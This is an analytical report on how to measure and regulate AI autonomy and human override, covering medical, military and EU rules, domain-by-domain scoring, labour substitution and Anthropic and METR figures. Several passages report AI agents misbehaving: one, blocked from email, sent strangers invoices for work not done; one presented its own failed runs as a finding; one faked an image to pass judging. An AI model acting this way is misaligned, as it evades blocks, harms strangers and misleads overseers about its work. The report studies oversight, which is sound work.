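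The last item on the list is the most unusual, since most rules about human approval concern only whether somebody approved. This one makes the capacity to override a legal condition, and a hurried clinician who signs everything would fail it. Inspectors would still need to decide how many outputs are too many for a clinician to review. They could test this by planting errors in the outputs, as an employer might in an agent's work, and counting how many the clinician catches.

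For systems that act before review, Utah's draft would also treat anyone with the authority or practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system as a health care provider, whom a patient could sue for malpractice. It would thus attach liability to both the power to direct an agent and the power to switch it off, which Ferreira distinguishes. At present, a licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription in the pilot, including those that no physician will see.

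### Weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance is.

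An autonomous weapon is supervised if its operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and unsupervised if she cannot. The operator of a supervised weapon is "on the loop".

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban either kind of weapon or require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on these weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that no single level of judgment suits every case. A commander might exercise judgment hours before an attack by choosing which weapon to send, where and for how long.

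Other requirements are easier to check. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or seek further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

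Some supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks by shooting at objects such as missiles. The supervisor of such a weapon may have only seconds to react, so her override capacity could be very low. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement about the task than about the supervision, because the weapon protects a known place and has a narrow class of targets, none of them people.

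#### What the US and China agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

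Even in writing, "involved" would be hard to verify, because it describes both an officer who approves each target and one who switches on a weapon and leaves the room. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. That earlier commitment covers one recognisable kind of decision, so each side at least knows what the other has promised.

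### The EU's general rule

The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of system, though it excludes those used only for military purposes and leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law. Article 3 defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". An explanatory recital adds that this means some degree of independence from human involvement. The phrase helps to decide what counts as AI, but it doesn't specify the levels or how to tell them apart.

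Article 14 is more specific. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
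- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or similar procedure.

The measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so providers have to rate autonomy without an official scale. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

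The Article 3 definition has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay it. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety law.

Article 14 covers every step of override capacity, but it concerns only what people are able to do. A provider could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and the overseer could still miss most errors. To find out how many errors overseers catch, a regulator would have to require a test with real overseers.

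### Rules for a general-purpose agent

These regimes measure different things, and each depends on some feature of its task.

| Regime | What an inspector can measure | What makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| California's driving permits | Whether the car stayed within its permitted roads and conditions | Maps and sensors can define the conditions |
| Utah's acne pilot | The share of prescriptions reviewed, and how often physicians agreed | Many similar cases, which physicians know how to judge |
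| Directive 3000.09 | Whether officials approved the weapon, and whether it stays within its time and area | A military chain of command |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether an overseer can understand, reverse and stop the system | Enough time to act |

A general-purpose agent might both book flights and reconcile accounts, so a map can't define its operating domain. The closest substitute is a list of the tools, accounts and sums of money it may use. The freeway ban suggests that blocking the agent's access to a folder of confidential files is safer than telling it to leave them alone.

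Sampling and agreement rates suit an agent that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. A retailer could copy the acne pilot almost exactly by having a clerk approve the first 100 refunds, review the next few hundred after they are issued, and then audit a tenth of later ones, returning to prior approval after a serious mistake. The method does not suit an agent that builds one large piece of software, because there are no similar cases to sample and competent programmers might disagree about the design. It could still apply to actions that recur within the project, such as installing a package or changing a live database.

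The directive's standard of appropriate human judgment could apply to any agent, but it includes little that an inspector could measure. Its limits on time and area are easier to adapt to AI agents, since a company can make an agent's permission expire after an hour and restrict the agent to one account.

A power to stop the system is useful for almost any agent if it also stops the agent's sub-agents and queued actions. It cannot undo a payment that has cleared or a message that someone has read. For those actions, Utah's draft definition of review is the better model, because it requires the reviewer to see the particular case before it takes effect and to have enough time and information to reject it. Reviewing every action this way would make most agents too slow to be worth using, so a company would first have to decide which of its agent's actions need such review, as prescriptions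 do.

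## Measuring autonomy across several decision domains

A retailer can work out fairly easily which of a refund agent's actions need prior review. This is harder if the agent also sets prices, orders stock and hires staff. An agent with full authority over refunds alone can do a lot of harm, but the harm is limited to refunds, and one manager knows what a bad refund looks like. An agent with moderate authority over money, messages and hiring may do less harm with any single decision, but its decisions affect one another, and probably nobody in the company can judge all of them.

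Suppose the agent may cut prices by up to 30% and may reorder anything that sells out. It cuts the price of a kettle to below cost, the kettles sell out, and it orders 500 more. The pricing manager sees a permitted discount, and the buyer sees a sensible response to strong demand, but the shop loses money on every kettle. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a hypothetical system in which permissions that different offices approved separately combine to allow an outcome that none of them allows alone.

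The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of domains. With n domains there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so expanding an agent from three domains to six raises the number of pairs from three to 15.

### Counting the domains

A decision domain has its own stakes, rules and accountable person, but counting domains by each of these criteria can give different totals. Counting by tool access gives yet another total, though assessors may be tempted to use it because they can read it from a permissions file. A hypothetical shop agent that pays refunds, gives discounts and places supplier orders illustrates the problem.

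| Criterion | How the decisions group | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Refunds and discounts (up to $50 each); orders ($5,000 each) | 2 |
| Rules | Refunds (consumer law); discounts (pricing policy); orders (supplier contracts) | 3 |
| Answerable person | Refunds and discounts (store manager); orders (buyer) | 2 |
| Tool access | Refunds and orders (payment account); discounts (till software) | 2 |

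Dividing domains by tool access is a better guide to an agent's technical reach than to the breadth of its decisions. It puts a $5 refund in the same domain as a $5,000 order if the agent uses the same tool for both. An agent with only an email account would have a single domain, even if it used the account to settle complaints, offer jobs and agree contracts.

Anyone who wants a higher count can also get one by splitting a domain. If the shop lists refunds for clothes and electronics as separate domains, its agent's count rises by one even though the agent has no more authority than before.

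A reasonable procedure is to group decisions first by the person who answers for them, because a company can look that up. The assessor then splits one person's decisions wherever different rules apply or a typical mistake costs at least ten times as much for some decisions as for others. This gives the shop agent three domains. The factor of ten is a choice, but another assessor can change it and see how the results change. The assessor should fix the list of domains before anyone looks at the agent's record, and the company should use the same list when it compares one year with the next. Any kind of decision that nobody answers for should have its own row.

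### Broad skill and broad authority

The best-known scales of breadth grade what a system can do without covering what it is allowed to do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies a system as narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It combines this with a performance scale that compares the system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

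A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. As of September 2023, ChatGPT was general but only "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, even though it was competent at short essays and simple code. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is narrow.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a general system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their work, proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that tests should cover.

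Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide generality into six grades:

- **G.0:** no task in any domain
- **G.1:** one task, such as a single game
- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- **G.3:** several domains that call for different cognitive abilities
- **G.4:** most domains of human cognitive work
- **G.5:** all of them

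Generality is one of four grades in an *agentic profile*. The autonomy grade runs from A.0 to A.5 and is adapted from the levels of driving automation. Goal complexity (GC.0 to GC.5) rises from one simple goal to many subgoals that the system has to balance, and at the top to goals it generates itself.

Efficacy (E.0 to E.5) combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system that only observes gets E.0. For any other system, the grade is in effect the sum of two scores. Impact adds one to three points, and the environment adds zero if it is simulated, one if the system can affect it only through people, or two if it is physical. A robot with minor physical impact therefore gets E.3, the same as a program with complete control of a simulation.

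| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

Averaging each row would hide differences between the systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 3.25 and the Waymo car 3.5, although the car can injure a pedestrian and can only drive, while the language model works in many fields and mostly affects the world through people. The grades are also only ranks, so it is unclear what their average would mean.

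Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that an agent's profile can change when a developer adds tools or memory, or puts the model into a service with hundreds of millions of users, so they favour reassessing agents for each deployment. They also use generality to help decide who should make the rules, because problems created by a specialised system mostly stay within its sector, while those created by a general system can spread to others.

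Their profile gives ChatGPT-3.5 a G.3 for breadth although it could not take any action online, so the grade reflects broad skill without the authority to act. The profile also gives each system a single autonomy grade, which does not suit an agent that pays refunds on its own but only drafts supplier orders. Morris and colleagues allow for such a case, writing that developers may deploy a general system "with differentiated autonomy levels in distinct circumstances". A measure of broad authority has to record those levels separately.

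### Agents that ran small businesses

An agent can also have broad authority without the skill to match. The startup Andon Labs has given AI agents real businesses to run. One agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists Luna's responsibilities as hiring, inventory, pricing, customers and vendors.

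Another agent, Mona, had $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. After about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent over $16,000, some of it on setup costs.

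When people stepped in depended on the domain. The baristas caught Mona's ordering mistakes, but often after the goods had been paid for and delivered. In Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The staff were good at noticing mistakes, but noticing is only one of the four steps of an override.

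Andon Labs limited in advance the harm that Luna's employment decisions could do. Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers Luna hired are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it first. Luna thus made decisions about people's jobs while Andon Labs was responsible for those decisions, which a single grade for the whole shop would not show.

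Blocking an agent in one domain can lead it to act in another. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the service providers blocked them. It then sent strangers invoices through the payment company Stripe, billing them $12,431 for work it had not done. People voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. An assessor who looked only at email would have recorded the block as a successful override.

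An agent may also use little of the broad authority it has been given. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models had to think up businesses and run them for profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and email, and that no human help was allowed. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports that Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. Because the businesses all had the same authority, the ranking mostly reflects how readily each model spent money.

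Better models may fix the ordering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Anthropic's office shop lost money when an agent first ran it, but newer models and tools made it profitable. Legal problems and manipulation by people remained.

### Three scores for one agent

Suppose the invented shop agent has the following record for one month:

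| Domain | Actions | Without approval | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1,000 | 95% | $5 |
| Discounts | 200 | 40% | $50 |
| Supplier orders | 20 | 0% | $5,000 |

The obvious summary is the share of its work that nobody approved. This is a weighted average,

S = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where uᵢ is the unapproved share in domain i and wᵢ is the weight of that domain. The result depends almost entirely on the weights:

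- **By action**, the agent acted without approval 1,030 times out of 1,220, or 84%.
- **By domain**, with equal weights, the average of 95%, 40% and 0% is 45%.
- **By money**, it moved $8,750 out of $115,000 without approval, or 8%.

All three figures are correct. The first measures how often the agent acts alone, and the last measures how much of the money moves without human involvement. A vendor could truthfully advertise the agent as 84% autonomous and also tell a regulator that it is 8% autonomous.

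The average over domains also depends on how decisions are divided into domains. Splitting refunds into clothes and electronics raises the average from 45% to 58%. Grouping refunds with orders, because both use the payment account, raises it to 67%.

A score can also fail to reflect the change that matters most. If the shop lets the agent place half of its supplier orders alone, the share of actions the agent takes alone rises only from 84% to 85%, but the share weighted by money rises from 8% to 51%. Any average over actions has this weakness, including averages from Anthropic's records, where software work supplies nearly half of the actions. Weighting by money would show this change, but it doesn't work for a dismissal or a rude message, because neither has an obvious price.

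### One row per domain

An evaluator can instead treat each domain separately and record what the agent is allowed to do, how well people can stop it and how often it acts without approval. The permissions and override figures below are also invented.

| Domain | Granted authority | Override capacity | Unapproved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Pays any refund up to $20 that matches a receipt | 0.3 | 95% |
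| Discounts | Gives them to returning customers; the manager approves others | 0.6 | 40% |
| Supplier orders | Drafts only; the buyer signs each one | 0.9 | 0% |

The override column can be used to estimate how much money mistakes lose in each domain. Suppose one action in ten is wrong in every domain and each mistake wastes the full amount. The agent then makes $500 worth of bad refunds, and people fail to stop $350 of them. It gives $1,000 in bad discounts, of which $400 gets through. It drafts $10,000 worth of bad orders, and the buyer catches 90% of them by value, so $1,000 gets through on average. Ordering therefore loses the most money, even though its unapproved share is zero. Raising the buyer's catch rate to 95% would save $500, more than catching every bad refund.

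Each row needs its own evidence, as each group of medications does in Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions. Zhao and colleagues apply a similar rule when they grade studies of agents that repair online services. If a company has tested its data collector in live use but its diagnosis only on old records, they credit the diagnosis only with the test on old records.

Separate rows for each domain would still not reveal the problem with the cheap kettles, because each row could look fine on its own. The company should therefore also list the pairs of domains where a decision in one triggers a decision in the other, such as discounts and orders, and name someone who sees both.

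### A profile or an index

The case for one overall number is mostly practical. A buyer comparing 40 products will not read a separate table for each, and a law that applies above some level of autonomy needs a threshold that a company can tell it has crossed. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to provide such thresholds by defining levels from fixed automation to full artificial general intelligence, with numeric cutoffs for autonomy, generality and other properties.

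Those thresholds also show that someone who saw only the autonomy scores could rank two levels in the wrong order. Fixed automation, the lowest level, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows. The level above it requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks, but it also requires success with at least three tools, among other things.

A compromise is to keep the scores separate and use them to assign a level. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines its index as a list of scores, one for each family of abilities, such as memory or tool use. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family, so excellent reasoning cannot make up for poor memory. This rule suits claims about ability, because a system's weakest ability often determines whether it can do a job.

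A legal threshold meant to limit danger should apply as soon as any single domain crosses it. If the lowest domain set an agent's level, the shop agent would fall below any threshold above zero because it places no orders alone, and giving an agent an additional, closely supervised task could lower its level without reducing its other powers. A law could, for example, require an outside audit of any agent that moves more than $5,000 a month without approval in a single domain where override capacity is below 0.8. An inspector could check that from the table without weighing refunds against dismissals.

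The table also supports some comparisons between agents. One agent is more autonomous than another under any sensible weights if it has at least as much authority in every domain, is no easier to stop in any of them, and has more authority or is harder to stop in at least one. If each agent is more autonomous than the other in some domain, the ranking again depends on the weights.

A rule that applies to each domain separately has a loophole, because many small powers can add up. The shop agent gives $4,750 in refunds and $4,000 in discounts without approval, each under the $5,000 limit. A second limit on the total, set below the combined $8,750, would catch this. That total is a kind of index, but it is measured in dollars, so hiring and messages would still need their own limits.

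## Autonomous AI and labour-substituting AI

*Labour-substituting AI* does work that people would otherwise be paid to do. Whether a system fits this definition depends on who would have done the work without it, while its autonomy depends on who makes the decisions and who can overrule them. For example, the hypothetical shop agent drafts supplier orders that a buyer signs. If a purchasing clerk used to draft them, the agent has taken over the clerk's paid work but cannot place orders without the buyer's signature.

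Economists can discuss the replacement of work without mentioning authority. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, calls AI a form of "synthetic labor" because it does cognitive tasks such as translation, forecasting and document review. Translation is labour whether or not the translator, human or software, decides what gets published.

### Four combinations

| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
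|---|---|---|
| **Replaces much paid work** | Machine translation that an editor approves | A Waymo robotaxi |
| **Replaces little paid work** | A ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots | Anthropic's monitor, which blocks dangerous actions by its AI agents |

A translation program replaces hours that a translator would have billed, but an editor can still change any sentence or refuse to publish. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes a similar arrangement at a newsletter, where an AI agent took assignments from an editor and wrote the section that a journalist normally writes. The trial showed that an agent could do some of the journalist's paid work, but the journalist still has the job.

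A robotaxi does the work a taxi company would pay a driver to do, and nobody approves its turns. It doesn't fully replace human labour, because Waymo pays remote staff to respond to the cars' requests for guidance. A ground proximity warning system leaves the response to the pilots, and it adds a check that no airline was paying a separate employee to make.

Anthropic's monitor examines what the company's AI agents are about to do and stops or changes dangerous actions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. If a person needed ten seconds to check each decision, the same work would have required about 17,000 full-time employees. Anthropic would not have hired them, so the monitor replaces almost no paid work, even though it blocks thousands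 of actions a month without human approval.

It is often hard to establish what would have happened without the AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. An analyst who counts human-equivalent time would record four years of replaced labour. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that would not have been done otherwise, in which case they replaced no labour.

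#### Products with people behind them

Some companies sell a product as AI while hidden workers do much of the job. Such a product replaces less labour and has less autonomy than its buyers think. The *operational autonomy coefficient*, a measure proposed to expose this, is the share of tasks that a system completes without a person having to step in. One system scored 0.38, so people had to step in on 62% of tasks.

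The coefficient is a useful check on advertising, but it does not distinguish human labour from human authority. Suppose two products both score 0.38, so that people are involved in 62 of every 100 tasks. In the first product, hidden staff do those 62 tasks from scratch at ten minutes each, which takes more than ten hours. In the second, a clerk approves each of the 62 in five seconds, which takes about five minutes in total. A buyer who wants to know what she is paying for should therefore ask how many minutes of human work each task takes and what people do in that time.

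### The economics of replacing a task

Economists usually study automation by treating production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm can give to a person or a machine. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reviews this literature. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's version, automation displaces people from some tasks, while new tasks can raise demand for workers elsewhere. The machine's productivity alone therefore doesn't determine the effect on employment.

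The review also warns against measures of "exposure", which estimate how much of an occupation AI could affect. Exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment are separate stages. For example, a translator in a highly exposed occupation, whose employer has bought translation software, can still be employed full time to check its output.

Banerjee and colleagues' own model compares costs. A firm minimises cost by giving a task to AI if the AI's cost, adjusted for risk, is lower than a person's. In simplified form, the condition is

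F/n + m + ρ_A < w + ρ_H

F is the fixed cost of developing the system, n is the number of times the firm uses it, and m is the cost of each use. w is the cost per task of using a person. The two ρ terms are the expected costs of problems such as errors, legal trouble and lost reputation for the AI, and mistakes and absence for the person.

Suppose a clerk paid $20 an hour takes five minutes to process a refund, so her labour costs $1.67 per refund, and her mistakes cost another 10 cents. A program costs $50,000 to develop and 10 cents per refund to run, and its mistakes cost 50 cents per refund. Over 100,000 refunds, the program costs $1.10 per refund and the clerk $1.77, so the firm should use the program. Over 10,000 refunds, the same program, with the same capabilities, costs $5.60 per refund, so the clerk is much cheaper.

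None of the terms represents who may approve the refund. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully account for how firms divide decision rights and accountability between people and AI. A firm could add the cost of a human check to m, but the model would still determine only who does the task, not who should have final authority.

### Tests on paid work

A cost model depends on evidence that AI can do the job to a standard somebody would pay for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests this on freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, covering 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Human judges compare its work with the professional's,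 and the *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they find the agent's work at least as good.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 successfully completed 15.8% of the projects in the Center's index, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5%. The Center does not calculate time horizons from the index because agents did no worse on projects that took people longer.

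OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, from nursing to law, with assignments that are shorter on average than those in the Remote Labor Index. Professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons in late 2025. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the work tested, because GDPval supplies the context in the prompt and mostly requires documents, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require an agent to operate design or video software. Neither percentage measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

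Replacing the human judges with AI agents would make such tests cheaper, but so far it doesn't work well. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge the freelance projects, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model itself, and agents are still poor at using the software needed to do that.

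#### Epoch AI's trial on its own jobs

The research group Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

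All of those outputs would have needed to be revised or discarded. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who trusted the write-up would have learned something false, which may be worse than having no write-up.

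Epoch AI repeated the trial with newer models on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the employee standard.

This is good evidence that AI cannot yet take over these jobs whole, but it doesn't show that AI replaces none of the work in them. Epoch had already removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as staff do less and less of the original job. A model's work can also save time when it fails the test. If an analyst needs six hours to write a report but only two to repair a model's draft, the model has replaced four hours of the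 analyst's work.

Like time horizons, these scores do not measure authority, so a model could score 100% on all three tests and still need a person's approval every time it acts.

### Anthropic's code and Anthropic's research

Anthropic has published figures on both the work Claude does and the work it leads. The company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August.

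The code figure counts contributions by who wrote them. Anthropic gave a similar figure for May, when Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. An engineer who tells Claude what to build, rejects two versions and accepts the third may add nothing to the human share, although she made every important decision. The figure is therefore a poor measure of who directs the work, though it is a reasonable measure of who writes the code.

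The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 specific kinds of task at the bottom. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model then rated each kind on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises.

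Measured this way, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and none reached AL5. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and Claude. This share is similar to the code figure but measures something different, because a researcher's work on a problem with Claude counts towards it even if she writes everything herself.

The estimate has obvious weaknesses. Claude both carried out the investigation and assigned the ratings, and a small change in where it draws the line between collaborating and leading could change the 26% figure substantially. The total also depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. But the estimate comes much closer to measuring autonomy than the code share does, because the scale is based on what the person still has to do.

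Human supervision can be limited at this volume. IT之家 reports that a second monitoring system reviews what Anthropic's agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Software selects about 50 of these for a person to read. The rest may well be harmless.

#### What METR found

METR instead estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

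*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been about 1.2 without AI. So AI that writes nine-tenths of the code seems to have made progress less than twice as fast, which is a large effect but far smaller than the tenfold gain one might infer from the code share.

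Part of the reason is that researchers do much besides coding. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, but have increased it by well under eight times. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

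An outside estimate is more useful here than employees' beliefs. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied their output by four, but Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in the company's February risk report for, among other things, its small sample, its framing and its reliance on questions that people answer inaccurately.

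METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is a serious limitation because outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, on which AI does best.

None of this establishes how much authority Claude holds. Research could go twice as fast because Claude makes more of the decisions, or because people make the same decisions and get the results sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

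### Definitions that combine the two

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines autonomy and the ability to outperform people at work, and it is unclear how it applies to a system that has only one of them. Suppose a future model outperforms people at most jobs, but every company that uses it requires a manager to approve its actions. The model would fail the definition if "autonomous" refers to authority and pass if it refers to the ability to work alone. If it refers to authority, the same model would become AGI once the companies stopped requiring approval.

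Morris and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rating autonomy on a separate scale and by arguing that a definition of AGI should require only that a system be capable of substituting for labour. Requiring actual substitution, they argue, would make the answer depend on laws and social attitudes. Their autonomy scale still lists mass labour displacement as a risk of the level at which AI leads and a person gives guidance, but displacement could happen at a much lower level. For example, a translation program that waits for an editor's approval is low on any scale of autonomy, yet it can put most of a firm's translators out of work.

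Confusing autonomy with labour substitution can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. A law requiring human approval of every AI decision would preserve some human control, but it would save few jobs if one editor can approve the work of ten translation programs. Retraining translators would help with their lost income but would not fix a monitor that blocks the wrong actions. Readers can also mistake a measure of how much work AI does for a measure of how much control it has. By Anthropic's own ratings, people still do more than supervise in about three-quarters of its research and development, though "AI writes 90% of the code" can sound as if software runs the company.

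### Whether replacing people moves authority

Autonomous AI and labour-substituting AI will plausibly converge anyway, because many people are paid to make decisions. A bank employs a loan officer to approve or refuse loans, so software that replaces her has to do the same. Platformer's journalist has already moved from automating a writer's job to trying out Claude Fable 5 in the boss's job. If AI replaces a layer of managers, the company also loses the people who could have overruled the layer below.

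Competition also pushes firms to drop human checks. Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to process a refund and one minute to check a program's draft. If she checks every draft, the program can save at most 80% of her labour, however fast it gets. A rival that drops the check saves all of it and refunds its customers immediately. Anthropic expects a similar problem with its own code, where human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes. It already has Claude review proposed changes before they merge. If Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right that supervisors lose skill when they stop doing the work, supervisors will also catch fewer errors over time, which makes it easier to justify dropping the checks.

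Economists have studied a version of this among people. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss finds out which project is best with probability E, and a subordinate finds out with probability e. A boss who knows chooses for herself. A boss who doesn't know accepts the subordinate's proposal if he has one, so the subordinate effectively decides with probability

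(1 − E)e

Suppose a program takes the subordinate's place and finds a good option 90% of the time. If its supervisor knows enough to judge 60% of the cases herself, the program effectively decides 36% of all cases (0.4 × 0.9). If the firm triples her caseload and she can judge only 20%, the program decides 72%, even though she keeps her title and her right to refuse.

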